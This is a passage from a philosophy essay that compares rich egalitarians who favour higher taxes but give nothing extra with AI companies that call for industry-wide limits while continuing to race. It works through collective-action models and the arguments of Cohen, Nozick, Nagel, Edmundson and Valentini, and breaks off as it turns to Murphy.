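# Rich people who want higher taxes but pay no extra, compared with AI companies that want binding rules but keep racing

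## The charge of inconsistency and what it assumes

People often campaign for a rule that would burden them without following it voluntarily in the meantime. Some rich people want governments to tax the rich more, but pay only what current law requires. Some AI companies want governments to limit how fast anyone may develop AI, but keep building more capable systems. When the investor Warren Buffett called for higher taxes on people like himself, critics invited him to write the government a cheque, and critics now tell AI companies that they are free to slow down whenever they like. The tax dispute is older and philosophers have analysed it in detail, while most of the AI dispute has taken place since 2023.

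Frontier developers are the few firms that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that Californian law covers any entity that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model that takes a very large amount of computing power. These companies are racing in the sense that each keeps training stronger models quickly, partly for fear of what happens if a rival gets there first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a choice between slowing down, which might mean falling behind, and pressing ahead, which might mean losing control of what they build. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published calls for limits on the whole industry, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic's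 chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," but no such law existed and the models kept getting more powerful.

### What it means to support a rule

The general charge is that someone says everyone should be made to do X, and could do X now, but does not. Some critics conclude that this person is contradicting themselves, others that they do not mean what they say, and others that they are doing wrong. None of these conclusions follows without a further premise, which critics seldom state, that anyone who thinks everyone should be made to do X must also think each person should do X whether or not anyone else does.

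That premise is plainly false in ice hockey. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) by quoting a 1969 *Newsweek* story on why professionals still played without helmets after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had taken a stick in the brain. One star blamed vanity, but many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that it was foolish to go without, and that he did so because the others did, adding: "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them". Hockey players who vote in secret ballots almost always favour a helmet rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005). It makes sense for a player to go without a helmet and still favour the rule, because wearing one puts him at a disadvantage only when his opponents don't.

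"I support the rule" can mean at least three things, and the charge of inconsistency treats them as the same. A person may prefer a world with the rule to one without it, may be ready to obey the rule once it binds everybody, or may believe they must already do what the rule would require. Only the third view conflicts with not doing it now. Holding one of these views does not commit a person to the others. A tax cheat can vote for higher taxes while planning to dodge them, and a citizen who votes against a tax can still pay it without complaint. Someone who thinks the rich must give their money away today may even oppose a law that forces them to, because they believe giving should be voluntary.

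Conditional support is willingness to bear a burden provided that the others concerned bear it too, while unconditional sacrifice means bearing it whatever they do. Milton Friedman, an economist who opposed most of the welfare programmes of his day, gave a classic statement of conditional support in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that people might be "willing to contribute to the relief of poverty, provided everyone else did", but unwilling to give the same amount without that assurance. Poverty distressed him, he explained, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid for it. He thought public pressure could get the others to pay in a small community but mostly could not in a large, impersonal one, and he accepted this as a justification for the state to step in. The hockey player and Friedman's reluctant donor have both offered conditional support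 without promising an unconditional sacrifice, so neither breaks a promise by holding back.

### Inconsistency, insincerity and failure in a duty

The critic could draw three conclusions about a person, and any one can be true without the others. A person is inconsistent if the principles or intentions they profess call for doing X now and they do not do it. They are insincere if they do not hold the view they profess. They fail in a duty if morality requires them to do X now and they do not, whatever they have said about it.

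Schelling's hockey story also contains a good example of inconsistency alone. After seeing Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, announced that he was going to start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said. Schelling remarked that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he wore none. Unlike his anonymous colleague, Awrey had attached no condition about the other players, so playing without a helmet was inconsistent with what he had said. But nothing suggests that he was lying at the time, and he arguably wronged nobody, since he risked only his own injury.

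A millionaire might say that she would gladly pay a higher tax if everyone like her did, and say it because she is sure the tax will never pass. Her only fault is insincerity, since her conduct fits her words. Another millionaire might think all redistribution is theft and give nothing away. If the rich have a duty to give, his only fault is failing in it, since he is consistent and sincere. A critic who minds only inconsistency has no complaint against him, which is odd, since he does no more for the poor than the rich campaigner does and also votes against them.

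Not following a rule before it exists is weak evidence that someone's support for it is insincere. Until others comply, people who sincerely support the rule but will act only if others do behave the same way as people who are pretending. Better evidence is how they vote on the rule in a secret ballot, or whether their lobbyists work for or against it.

In everyday talk, the word "hypocrite" covers all of this. *Hypocrisy in Politics* (O'Brien and Whelan, 2022) starts from a minimal definition of hypocrisy as a mismatch between what people say, especially about what others should do, and what they do themselves. It points out that the mismatch may come from lying, double standards, self-deception or weakness of will, and that the accusation lumps these together although they are not equally bad. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* uses a stricter definition, which requires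 both a pair of inconsistent actions or attitudes and a moral vice, so neither weakness of will nor a change of mind is enough.

O'Brien and Whelan also argue that hypocrisy is weak evidence about whether the hypocrite's claim is right. A socialist's taste for luxury, for example, is no argument against socialism. At most, they say, hypocrisy may show that what the person advocates is difficult and that there are pressures against doing it. One can go a little further in the two cases here. If rich people readily paid extra tax and AI companies readily slowed down on their own, there would be less need for rules to make them. A supporter's failure to act without the rule is therefore, if anything, slight evidence that the rule is needed.

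### Ten people and a common fund

This leaves open whether someone who supports a rule ought to act alone. The answer depends a good deal on what acting alone would achieve, as a small numerical example can show.

Ten people can each pay 10 into a common fund. Each payment gives 3 to each of the ten, including the payer, so a payment costs 10 and produces 30. If all ten pay, each receives 30 and gains 20. If only one pays, that person gets back 3 and loses 7. The other nine get 3 each, or 27 between them, so the group still gains 20.

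If m of the other nine people pay, the tenth gets 3m by keeping the money and 3(m + 1) − 10, or 3m − 7, by paying. Keeping the money is better by 7 whatever the others do, but if everybody reasons this way, everybody gets nothing when they could each have had 20. This is a collective action problem, in which all do better if all contribute but each does better by not contributing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses the term more broadly, to include other conflicts of interest that can leave everyone worse off.) When holding back is best for each person whatever the others do, as it is here, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, four farmers can each put $10 into an irrigation project, and every contribution is worth $8 to each farm. A farmer who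 contributes alone loses $2, but if all four contribute, each gains $22.

This is the additive version, because every payment adds the same amount of good. The case for paying alone is strong. It costs the payer 7 and brings the others 27, so anyone who gives other people's gains a little over a quarter of the weight of their own will pay. A person who claims to care about the other nine as much as about herself but keeps her 10 is inconsistent, though her conduct contradicts that claim rather than her support for the rule.

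One further defence is that she is not free riding if nobody is paying, because there are no contributions for her to benefit from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual complaint against free riders is that they take a privilege which they rely on others not to take. That complaint does not apply when everyone holds back, but it would start to apply once some of the ten had paid.

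A group can also act together without waiting for everyone. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members come out ahead by contributing even if nobody else does. In the additive version k is 4, because three people who each pay 10 would get back only 9 each, while four would get back 12. The six who stay out do better still, since they get 12 without paying. The four may resent them, but each still gains 2 by going first.

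The threshold version differs only in that the fund pays out nothing unless at least eight people pay, just as a sea wall is useless until it is finished. A lone payer now loses the whole 10 and nobody gains anything, so she has no reason to pay, however much she cares about the other nine. But holding back is no longer always best for oneself. If exactly seven others have paid, the eighth payment releases 24 for each of the ten, and the person who makes it gains a net 14.

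David Hume described the smallest case of this in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. When a project needs eight of ten people to pay, whether it makes sense to pay depends on what the others are likely to do. If each payment is 10 and the eighth is worth 240 to the group, paying does more good on average than it costs when the chance that exactly seven others will pay is above 1 in 24.

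Economists call the extreme form an "assurance problem", in which contributing becomes the best choice if all the others contribute. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, recounts how Amartya Sen distinguished it in 1967 from the "isolation paradox", in which not contributing is always better for oneself. The common fund becomes an assurance problem if the threshold rises from eight to ten. People in that position need no penalties to make them pay, because, as Heckathorn (1996) notes, the assurance that the others will cooperate is motive enough. So in the threshold version, a sincere supporter who won't pay alone can still usefully sign a pledge to pay once enough others have signed. The signer pays nothing if they never do, and someone who demands the rule but refuses the pledge gives better grounds for suspicion than someone who merely has not paid.

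The offset version changes a different thing. Here there is no threshold, but those who do not pay react to those who do, and undo a fraction r of the good. They need not be spiteful. Schelling mentions a turnpike with an endless supply of drivers: however many people leave their cars at home, others take the space and the road stays as crowded as before. A lone payment now yields 30(1 − r) to the group. If r is 0.9 it yields 3, at a cost of 10. The payer gets back 0.3 and the other nine share 2.7. The break-even point for the group is an r of two thirds. On Schelling's turnpike r is 1 and restraint achieves nothing, and if r were above 1 it would do harm. (The sum leaves out whatever the others gain for themselves by reacting. Whalers who catch what a restrained crew has spared do keep the whales.)

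The offset shrinks as more people pay, because fewer are left to undo the good. Suppose each person who does not pay undoes a tenth of what the payers achieve. With one payer, there are nine such people, so r is 0.9. With six payers, there are four, so r falls to 0.4 and each payer receives 10.8 for a payment of 10. Six is the smallest number of payers at which each of them gains. When all ten pay, r is zero and each gains 20, as in the additive version.

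| Version | Each person's gain if all pay | Lone payer | Other nine together | Whole group, from a lone payment | Smallest group that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +20 | −7 | +27 | +20 | 4 |
| Threshold of eight | +20 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 8 |
| Offset, r = 0.9 | +20 | −9.7 | +2.7 | −7 | 6 |

In all three versions, a person can consistently support the rule and keep the 10. The rule would gain her 20, while paying alone would lose her 7, 10 or 9.7, depending on the version, so the same values can lead her to vote for the rule and not pay alone. A perfect altruist, who cares only about the group's total, would also vote for the rule, which is worth 200 to the group. She would pay alone in the additive version, but not in the threshold or offset version, where a lone payment leaves the group poorer.

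It therefore matters a great deal which version a real case resembles, and the usual label doesn't distinguish them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the frontier developers' position as the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which all may be safer if all slow down together but a company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the additive version, where a lone slowdown does a lot of good but hurts the company, equally as well as the offset version, where it does hardly any good.

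The example makes holding back easier to excuse than it usually is in real life, because the same ten people pay and benefit. Most of those who would benefit from higher taxes on the rich are not rich, and most of those whom a dangerous AI system could harm do not work for the company that built it. When the benefit goes mainly to outsiders, "I would end up worse off" is a poor excuse, because giving anything up involves a loss, even when a person has a duty to give it. "It would do no good" is a much better excuse, but it is a factual claim about thresholds and offsets, so the person who makes it can be asked for evidence.

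## G. A. Cohen's question to rich egalitarians

Rich people who favour equality but keep their money give both of these excuses and several others, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen examined each one. Cohen (1941–2009) grew up in a communist working-class home in Montreal, became known for his defence of Marx's theory of history and later held a chair at Oxford. He discussed the excuses in *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, the last of the Gifford Lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1996. In 2000 he published the argument as an article, *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (Cohen, 2000), and as the final chapter of a book with the same title.

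An egalitarian is someone who thinks justice requires much less economic inequality than now exists, though Cohen also considers people who want equality for other reasons. He imagines egalitarians in a society whose government does not bring about the equality they favour and will not do so. He asks whether they must live, as far as they can, by the norm they want the government to enforce.

In earlier lectures, Cohen had argued against John Rawls's theory of justice, which dominated political philosophy at the time. Rawls held that principles of justice apply to a society's basic rules, such as its property and tax laws, and that citizens who support and obey just rules may otherwise earn and spend as they please. He also allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, such as high pay that gets talented people to work harder. As Wolff (2011) explains in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, Cohen replied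 that talented people who truly wanted the worst off to do as well as possible would work just as hard without the extra pay if they could. If Cohen is right, egalitarians can't say that equality is a goal only for governments. But his argument was about a just society, and people in an unjust one may have special reasons for not acting alone.

### Why he asks egalitarians in particular

Cohen does not ask what morality requires of the rich in general. A rich person who sees nothing wrong with inequality is at least consistent. A poor egalitarian has little to give away. Only the rich egalitarian seems to have a principle that condemns her own bank balance, and Cohen wants to know whether it really does. He states the puzzle as three claims about a person, A:

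1. A believes in equality.
2. A is rich, which means that A does not give a relevant amount of money away.
3. A believes that A's behaviour is not out of line with A's own principles.

Cohen does not doubt the first claim. He thinks people can easily do what they believe to be wrong, so keeping the money does not prove that someone's belief in equality is insincere. He also does not ask how much blame such people deserve. He examines only the charge of inconsistency, which critics often treat as one with the charges of insincerity and failure in a duty.

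The third claim makes the puzzle hard. Someone who says "I ought to give more, but I'm no saint" has given up that claim by admitting that she falls short. Cohen would call her plea an excuse, which makes a person less open to criticism but leaves it true that she should have acted differently. A justification shows that she had no such obligation. A man who misses a friend's dinner because he fell asleep from exhaustion has an excuse. If he missed it because he was driving an injured stranger to hospital, he has a justification, though people often call both excuses. The rich egalitarians who interest Cohen admit no failure, so he tests everything they say as a justification.

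Cohen had met many rich egalitarians. In the 1970s he heard Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, take calls on a radio show when the party was nearly insolvent. One caller asked why Lever did not pay off the debt himself, since he would still have plenty left. Lever did not answer, and the host did not think he should. Cohen thought it was a good question, whatever the right answer was. He included himself in the criticism, since he gave away only a small part of his salary. He described himself as "quite poor as professors go", although Wolff, recommending the book on Five Books, guessed that he was in the top one percent of incomes.

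Cohen meant his title as a question about whether rich egalitarians can justify keeping their wealth, given their own beliefs, but readers often take it as an accusation. Brennan and Freiman (2021), in *If You're an Egalitarian, You Shouldn't be so Rich*, say Cohen claimed that egalitarians should not be rich, and argue that the case for this is even stronger than he thought. Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, points out that Cohen never claimed this.

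A rich egalitarian could say she has nothing to justify, because preferring an equal society implies nothing about how to behave in an unequal one. Cohen grants that this is logically consistent, but he gives an example of an equally consistent position that nobody would respect. Suppose that everyone in a society lives by an egalitarian norm except two rich people, one who hates equality and one who professes it. The second could say that the norm does not bind her yet, because the other's wealth would keep the society unequal even if she followed it. Cohen concludes that whether the defence works depends on why a person wants equality. If she thinks inequality is unjust, she needs to explain why she keeps money that is part of the injustice.

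### Excuses that giving does no good

Some egalitarians object mainly to the division between rich and poor, because it destroys community and makes people strangers to one another. Cohen imagines a country with eighty million poor people and twenty million rich ones. If one rich person gives her fortune away, she and a few of the poor end up slightly less poor than the rest of the eighty million, but the division remains. This resembles the threshold version of the common fund, where a lone payment achieves nothing.

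Cohen accepts the excuse only from someone who does not also think the division unjust. He asks why the division between rich and poor is hateful when the one between redheads and brunettes is not, and suggests that this is partly because the poor understandably see it as unjust. Someone who sincerely denies that it is unjust can keep her money without inconsistency, but few campaigners for higher taxes on the rich would want to defend themselves that way.

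Other egalitarians want as many people as possible to have enough resources for a good life, and say that only the state can achieve this. A critic could tell them to top up the incomes of people just below that threshold until they, the donors, are only just above it. They can reply that nobody can tell exactly who is just below the threshold, so a donor might lift no one over it and fall below it herself. Cohen thinks this may excuse a moderately well-off professor but not the very rich, who can pay for an operation that turns a miserable life into a good one and still live comfortably.

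People in this group can also reply that thinking something good does not oblige anyone to bring it about. For example, Cohen might think London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings without having to found a society to promote them. He accepts this reply too, from anyone who thinks equality is desirable but not required by justice.

For those who do think justice requires it, the problem is harder. The rich egalitarian benefits from what she regards as an injustice, and she could give up the benefit in a way that helps those who suffer from that injustice. Cohen thinks she needs a reason for not doing so, though he does not claim that people must right every injustice they can.

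The usual reason is that her gift would be too small to make a difference. Suppose she is a single professor in Britain who earns £117,000 a year and takes home about £75,000 after income tax and national insurance. She believes that a just society would leave her with £30,000. That is enough to live on. *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026), published by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that studies poverty, puts the earnings a single adult needs for an acceptable standard of living at £31,500, or about £26,000 after tax. Her surplus is therefore about £45,000 a year.

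According to JRF's *Progress expected to stall as deep poverty and child poverty reach record levels*, a couple in very deep poverty with two children of primary-school age would need another £14,700 a year to escape poverty completely. The professor could give that much to three such families for £44,100 a year, which would keep twelve people out of poverty for as long as she kept paying. But JRF also estimates that nearly seven million people in the UK, about one in ten, live in very deep poverty, so she would be helping fewer than two in every million of them.

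Cohen replies that "negligible" can mean either proportionally small or unimportant. Helping twelve people out of seven million is negligible in the first sense, but it does not follow that it is unimportant, least of all to someone who cares about equality because of how badly off the poor are. Her gift can be worth making even if it does not transform the whole country.

He also notes that rich egalitarians nearly always give something. If the professor already gives £1,500 a year out of a sense of duty, she can hardly say that £44,100 is too little to bother with. She might answer that she barely notices giving £1,500, while giving £44,100 would change her life. That is reasonable, but she is then objecting to the cost of giving and conceding that it does some good.

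The excuse works better for people who value equality itself, meaning the relation between what different people have, because giving three families another £14,700 each makes no visible difference to the national distribution of income. It works badly for prioritarians, who want above all to improve the position of the worst off, because one rich person can do that for several people straight away. Cohen guesses that there are many more prioritarians. Making small gifts also counts against a person's claim to care only about equality, since such gifts may help particular people a lot but do almost nothing for equality.

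Marxists have a different reason for discounting gifts. They think the fundamental injustice is the unequal power of rich and poor, which charity doesn't change. Cohen answers that unequal incomes are also unjust, even if unequal power causes them, and that the donor can do something about incomes. He says it would be "grotesque" to refuse to help poor people because one deplores the system and not their poverty. He also doubts that power matters most morally, since much of what makes unequal power unjust is that it leads to unequal incomes and opportunities.

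The Marxist may reply that poor people should earn a decent living and keep their self-respect, and should not have to be grateful to the rich. Cohen would prefer that too, but where there are no decent jobs, the choice is between charity and continued misery. He asks whether the Marxist really prefers the misery.

A bolder excuse is that giving would do harm. Cohen finds two versions of it implausible. The first is that gifts cause confusion when only a few people give. Cohen sees no coordination problem here, which in effect puts gifts to the poor in the additive version of the common fund, where each payment does good whatever others do. This is a factual claim and could be false in some places. If a welfare office cut a family's benefits by a pound for every pound the professor gave them, her money would only help the government's budget. The second version is that help makes people dependent.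 Cohen thinks it wholly implausible that no gift could do significant good.

He takes a third version more seriously. A rich egalitarian may be able to do more for equality by keeping her money, because wealth gets her invitations, influential friends and free time for unpaid political work. She may even say that she buys her children an excellent education so that people with egalitarian values will hold powerful positions. Cohen thinks this defence is more credible where a democratic movement for equality is unlikely, and so more credible in the United States than in Britain. He says it would be dogmatic to rule it out everywhere. But it covers only the money she needs for the political work, so the professor cannot use it to keep £45,000 a year that she spends on holidays.

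### The excuse that equality is the state's job

The legal and political philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave egalitarians a way to accept that giving does good while denying that equality obliges them to give. He argued that because a state claims the right to govern everyone in its territory, it owes them all equal respect and concern, and must distribute resources equally among them. An individual claims no such right, and does not have to treat strangers as she treats her family and friends.

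Dworkin still thought that citizens share responsibility for an unjust state and must try to change its policy, for example by giving time or money to an egalitarian party. They also owe help to starving people out of compassion. But they do not have to give until they are left with what they would have in an equal society. On this view the professor should campaign and donate something to the party, but she does not have to give away the whole £45,000. If rich people were magically good at coordinating, Dworkin would say that they had to bring about equality together, but a person who knows that the others won't join in has no such duty.

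Cohen is less sure here and calls his objections doubts. He thinks a government could guarantee everyone a high minimum income, leave the rest to the market and still treat its citizens with respect. If so, the duty to distribute equally does not follow from the duty of equal concern. He also doubts that unequal distribution is bad only because it makes the state tyrannical. Dworkin himself imagines immigrants to an island who agree to divide its resources equally before they have decided whether to set up a state. Finally, if the duty comes from claiming a right to rule, Cohen does not see why it should fall on the people as a whole, who may claim no such right.

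The island example shows that equality can matter where there is no state. It helps less with Cohen's question, because the immigrants all divide the resources together and none of them has to give up a larger share alone.

### Excuses that giving costs too much

A rich egalitarian may say that everyone has a right to a private life free from social duties. Cohen agrees, but thinks the dispute is about how large that private space should be. A person who gives away most of her money can still choose what to eat, which religion to follow and whether to play football or chess. The excuse is stronger if her complaint is that she has to think constantly about the poor, which people in an equal society would not have to do.

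The philosopher Thomas Nagel had defended something close to this against Robert Nozick, a libertarian who rejected redistributive taxation. Nozick said that people who wanted to help the poor could do so privately, so the only purpose of making everyone pay was to force the unwilling. Nagel replied that a person may reasonably welcome a tax but refuse to give the same amount voluntarily. His two reasons were that she could not be sure others would give too, and that voluntary giving makes "excessive demands on the will", because she has to make a painful decision that the government would otherwise make for her.

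Cohen replies that she needs to take it only once, by signing a standing order at her bank. He then distinguishes an action's difficulty from its cost. Threading a needle is difficult but costs nothing, while writing a cheque for $5,000 is slightly easier than writing one for $3,445.66 but costs more. High cost can be a good reason not to do something, but difficulty alone is not a reason if the thing can be done. The main cost of giving is the loss of the money, which is the same when the state takes it. Giving voluntarily adds only the unpleasantness of deciding for oneself, which Cohen thinks is small.

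In Cohen's analogy, a comrade on a battlefield will die unless you lose a foot. Cutting it off yourself with a knife would be far worse than having somebody else do it, because you would have to keep going through the pain. But if pressing a button starts an electric knife five minutes later, it makes little difference who presses it. He thinks signing a standing order is like pressing the button.

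Cohen describes an imaginary polling station, an idea he owed partly to Martin Wilkinson. The professor finds a standing-order form beside her ballot paper. Her vote for the Equality Party will take effect only if it is the casting vote, and her standing order will take effect only if the party loses. If the party wins, it is certain to tax her £45,000, the same amount as the standing order, so she can't claim that signing one paper is a heavy burden on her will and signing the other is not. In a real election a vote hardly ever decides the result, so voting for a tax rarely costs the voter anything. But Cohen assumes that a sincere egalitarian would vote for it even if hers were the deciding vote.

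She can still refuse the standing order for Nagel's other reason, which is that she would be paying alone if the Equality Party lost, whereas all rich people would pay if it won. Her support is conditional on other rich people paying, and Cohen thinks this condition has some merit, because paying the same amount can be a greater sacrifice when others don't pay.

Much of the extra burden falls on the family. If Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father has to explain why he won't buy one for her. Poor parents face many hardships, but they do not have to refuse their children things that they could afford and that the neighbours' children have. The family also keeps the same peers after giving the money away, because the parents' jobs and education largely determine who those peers are. The children may resent the sacrifice when they grow up, and they may not be egalitarians themselves.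 Giving alone also makes it harder to compete for scarce goods. If every well-paid professor lost £45,000, houses near good schools would become cheaper, but if only one gave it up, the others would outbid her.

An unequal society is also riskier, because a person on an average income can fall below a decent minimum. An equal society would protect everybody from that. Cohen assumes that nobody has to make herself worse off than she would be under equality. A rich egalitarian can therefore argue that she may save for her children, and perhaps pay for their schooling, to insure them against bad luck. This argument would not permit extravagant spending.

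The last cost excuse is that people used to wealth suffer more from a drop in income than people who never had it. Cohen takes it from Fulvia Morgana, a millionaire Marxist in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, who says that she and her husband would not know how to be poor with dignity. He finds her mostly ridiculous but thinks she has a point, because someone who gave up a fortune might feel constantly deprived. That suffering counts if egalitarians want to equalise welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, but not if they want to equalise resources. Cohen thought that both welfare and resources matter, but he left applying this view to the excuse for later work.

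He notes that this excuse has force even if every rich person gives up their wealth. A steep tax would cause the same feeling of deprivation, so if the excuse is a good enough reason for a campaigner not to give, it is also a reason against the tax she supports. The bicycle argument avoids this problem, because the difference between Johnny and Molly would largely disappear if both fathers had to pay.

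### What Cohen leaves open

At the end of the Gifford Lectures text, Cohen sorts the excuses by what would follow if they were sound. If giving does no good or is not one's job, it is optional, and people who give deserve no special admiration. If giving costs too much, it is still optional, but people who give go admirably beyond their duty. If giving does harm, it is wrong. So an egalitarian who says that giving costs too much must admire the few who give anyway, while one who says that it does no good may think them merely misguided.

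Cohen reaches no definite answer on whether rich egalitarians can justify themselves. He said at the start that he wouldn't, because philosophers had written so little on the question. He acknowledges that rich egalitarians may have good reasons for not giving "extravagantly" in an unequal society, but he does not try to estimate how strong those reasons are, and he expects their strength to differ between societies. Pleasants reports that Cohen later added very little to this discussion.

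The excuses Cohen takes most seriously mostly concern how much to give. Suppose the professor gave £14,700 a year to one family and kept the other £60,300 of her take-home pay. She could still buy her daughter a bicycle and save for her, and four people would be out of poverty. Fear of falling behind her colleagues might justify giving far less than £45,000, but it would be much harder to use that fear to justify giving only £1,500.

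## Philosophers' answers: fair shares, the state's task and the duty to give anyway

Cohen's excuses all raise the general question of whether someone can support a compulsory scheme and have no duty to do alone what the scheme would make her do. Robert Nozick thought that people who say yes need to explain why. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he argued that the state may do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. He expected the objection that even people who care about the poor would give nothing unless everyone had to give.

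### Nozick's money orders

Nozick imagines a government that makes each rich person send a monthly money order to one poor person, whose identity the sender does not know. The rich people all support the scheme, but then the government stops requiring the payments. Nozick asks why anyone would stop giving, since each money order would still help its recipient whatever the other rich people did. He considers two kinds of reason. The payment might now achieve less of what the giver wants, or it might be a greater sacrifice for him.

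His money might achieve less by his own standards if he wanted poverty abolished and cared little about merely reducing it. Nozick replies that going from two poor people to one is as important as going from one to none, and that only an ideologue would deny it. He takes more seriously the belief that poor people's problems aggravate one another, so that helping one person achieves little unless his neighbours get help too. But that is no reason to stop paying while the others still pay. It only makes such giving hard to start, and Nozick suggests that campaigners for compulsion could work on getting people to start together.

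Giving alone might be a greater sacrifice than giving along with others, because the giver feels like a "sucker" when others get away with giving nothing, or because he falls behind them in the competition for things he wants. Nozick's remedy is for people who would all give if the others did to sign a contract to give on that condition, which makes a tax unnecessary. He expects little free riding, because each payment goes to a different recipient and has its own effect.

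Some rich people would refuse to give whatever the others did. If there are few of them, Nozick thinks those who are willing should ignore them and give anyway. If there are many, those who are willing want the state to force a lot of people to pay just to avoid feeling like suckers.

This is a good argument against someone who wants the tax only because they don't want to give alone. Most egalitarians want it because the refusers' money would help the poor. Nozick thinks the state may not take that money because the refusers are entitled to it, which egalitarians deny. His point about contracts does not depend on who is right. Ten professors who each say they would give £45,000 if the others did could sign standing orders this week, without waiting for Parliament.

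Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, asks whether Nozick's rich followers should give up some of their wealth. Nozick held that people are entitled to property only if they and its earlier owners came by it justly, but slavery and colonialism have shaped who owns what today. He suggested organising society so that the worst-off group does as well as possible, as a rough way of correcting such injustices. A rich libertarian who accepts this probably holds property that belongs to others. He can't wait for a redistributive tax, because he thinks such taxes are illegitimate, so Macleod concludes that he should hand over the excess even if other rich libertarians keep theirs.

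### Nagel's defence and a reply to it

Thomas Nagel answered Nozick in "Libertarianism without Foundations" (1975). Besides giving the two reasons that Cohen examined, about assurance and the strain on the will, he claimed that it can be right to force people to do something they have no duty to do unforced, such as helping the poor through taxes. Most people already accept the reverse, that there are things a person should do, such as thanking a friend, although nobody may force her to do them.

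If Nagel was right, a rich campaigner for higher taxes doesn't have to explain why she pays no extra. Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, argues that Nagel was wrong and that anyone who can rightly be forced to pay also has a duty to pay without being forced. Forcing people to do something takes much stronger reasons than asking them to, so Edmundson can't see how a reason could be strong enough to justify force yet too weak to create a duty.

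He tests this on a long list of possible counterexamples. In one, Pooh and some children are trapped in a cave behind a boulder, which will move only if they all pull on a rope. The children are too dejected to pull. Pooh has no duty to pull alone, since it would achieve nothing, but forcing him would be pointless for the same reason. In another, a pickpocket named Oliver lives among prosperous thieves and comes to believe the police should end theft. If he alone stops stealing, his family will fall behind the neighbours and his children will lose their good school. Edmundson thinks Oliver must obviously stop anyway.

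The boulder example supports Edmundson's argument less than he supposes. People who support a rule want it to bind everyone at once. Someone can consistently say that a leader should make the whole party pull and that nobody needs to pull alone until he does. Edmundson shows only that it would be wrong to force Pooh to pull while the children sit idle, which no supporter of the rule proposes. He nearly grants this when he discusses school uniforms. Perhaps a school ought to require them, he says, but it would be absurd to send a child home today for not wearing one.

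Edmundson would answer that a gift to the poor, unlike one pupil wearing a school uniform, does good even without a rule requiring it. That is true, but the duty then depends on how much good the gift does, not on a general link between what the state should force people to do and what they should do anyway. Oliver's case has a different weakness as an analogy, because he takes other people's property, which is wrong whatever the police do, while the rich campaigner keeps what is legally hers. Egalitarians and their opponents disagree partly about whether she is also keeping something that belongs to others.

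Nagel became less confident. In his 2000 review of Cohen's book, which Paul (2023) quotes in *Paradoxes of Egalitarianism*, he admitted that he had no answer to Cohen's question. He wrote that he could give away all his income above the national average and "it wouldn't kill me". He wasn't going to do so, but every egalitarian justification he could think of for keeping the money struck him as a rationalization. According to Pleasants, Nagel also mentioned a colleague who responded to Cohen's question by deciding that he wasn't an egalitarian.

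### The state's task and the citizen's

Followers of John Rawls have a more developed reason for leaving equality to the state. Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty to support and obey just institutions, which binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. Where such institutions do not exist yet, people must help to create them if they can do so without sacrificing too much. This amounts to a division of labour in which institutions secure justice and citizens support those institutions.

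Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, explains why the work divides this way. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and no single person can secure a just distribution across a society, because that requires control over what many other people do. Even the effect of a small contribution is uncertain, because it depends on how others react. A capable state can coordinate everyone. So if a society is unjust because it taxes the rich too lightly, justice requires rich people to campaign for higher taxes, but not to transfer money on their own.

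Reform also takes many people, however, and in an unjust society many of them won't help. Valentini argues that when this makes one person's share of the work pointless, that person need not do it. The more people fail to do their part, the less justice requires of the rest, which Valentini admits is counterintuitive. But in her view the rich still have a duty of beneficence, which means using their own resources to help people in need, and in a very unjust world most of what they owe comes from this duty.

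She illustrates the difference with a woman, Jenny, and a hungry man, Carl. If Jenny runs a meal service that Carl has paid for and relies on, he can demand his meals, and the state may force her to deliver them. If she is travelling abroad and comes across him hungry, she would do wrong to ignore him, but he can only ask, and he should be grateful if she helps. On Valentini's view, poor families can likewise demand help from the state, but can only ask for it from a rich campaigner who acts alone, even though the campaigner would do wrong to ignore them.

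A rich campaigner who says that equality is the state's job may therefore be right about justice and still have to give. A gift of £14,700 lifts a family of four out of poverty whether she gives it as a duty of justice or of beneficence. Under the Rawlsian argument, she has more freedom to choose how much to give and to whom, since beneficence does not tie her to the amount that a just tax would take.

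Macleod is more lenient. He considers a rich socialist who believes in democracy and collective action as well as equality. She campaigns, gives away part of her excess and would willingly pay more if enough fellow citizens voted for it, but she won't carry a burden that others like her refuse. Macleod calls her conduct decent, meaning permissible but short of good. Giving away the whole excess would be good, though probably not heroic. He compares her to a player who thinks the rules of a game give him an unfair advantage and supports changing them, but keeps playing by them in the meantime. The comparison makes her look better than it should, because the player's opponents lose only a game. Even Macleod assumes that a rich socialist who gives nothing to the cause acts wrongly.

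### How much one person owes when nine others give nothing

Liam Murphy gives a more exact answer to how much people should give. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), he rejected the Rawlsian division of labour, arguing that the same basic principles apply to institutions and to personal conduct. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he asked what people owe when others do not do their part.

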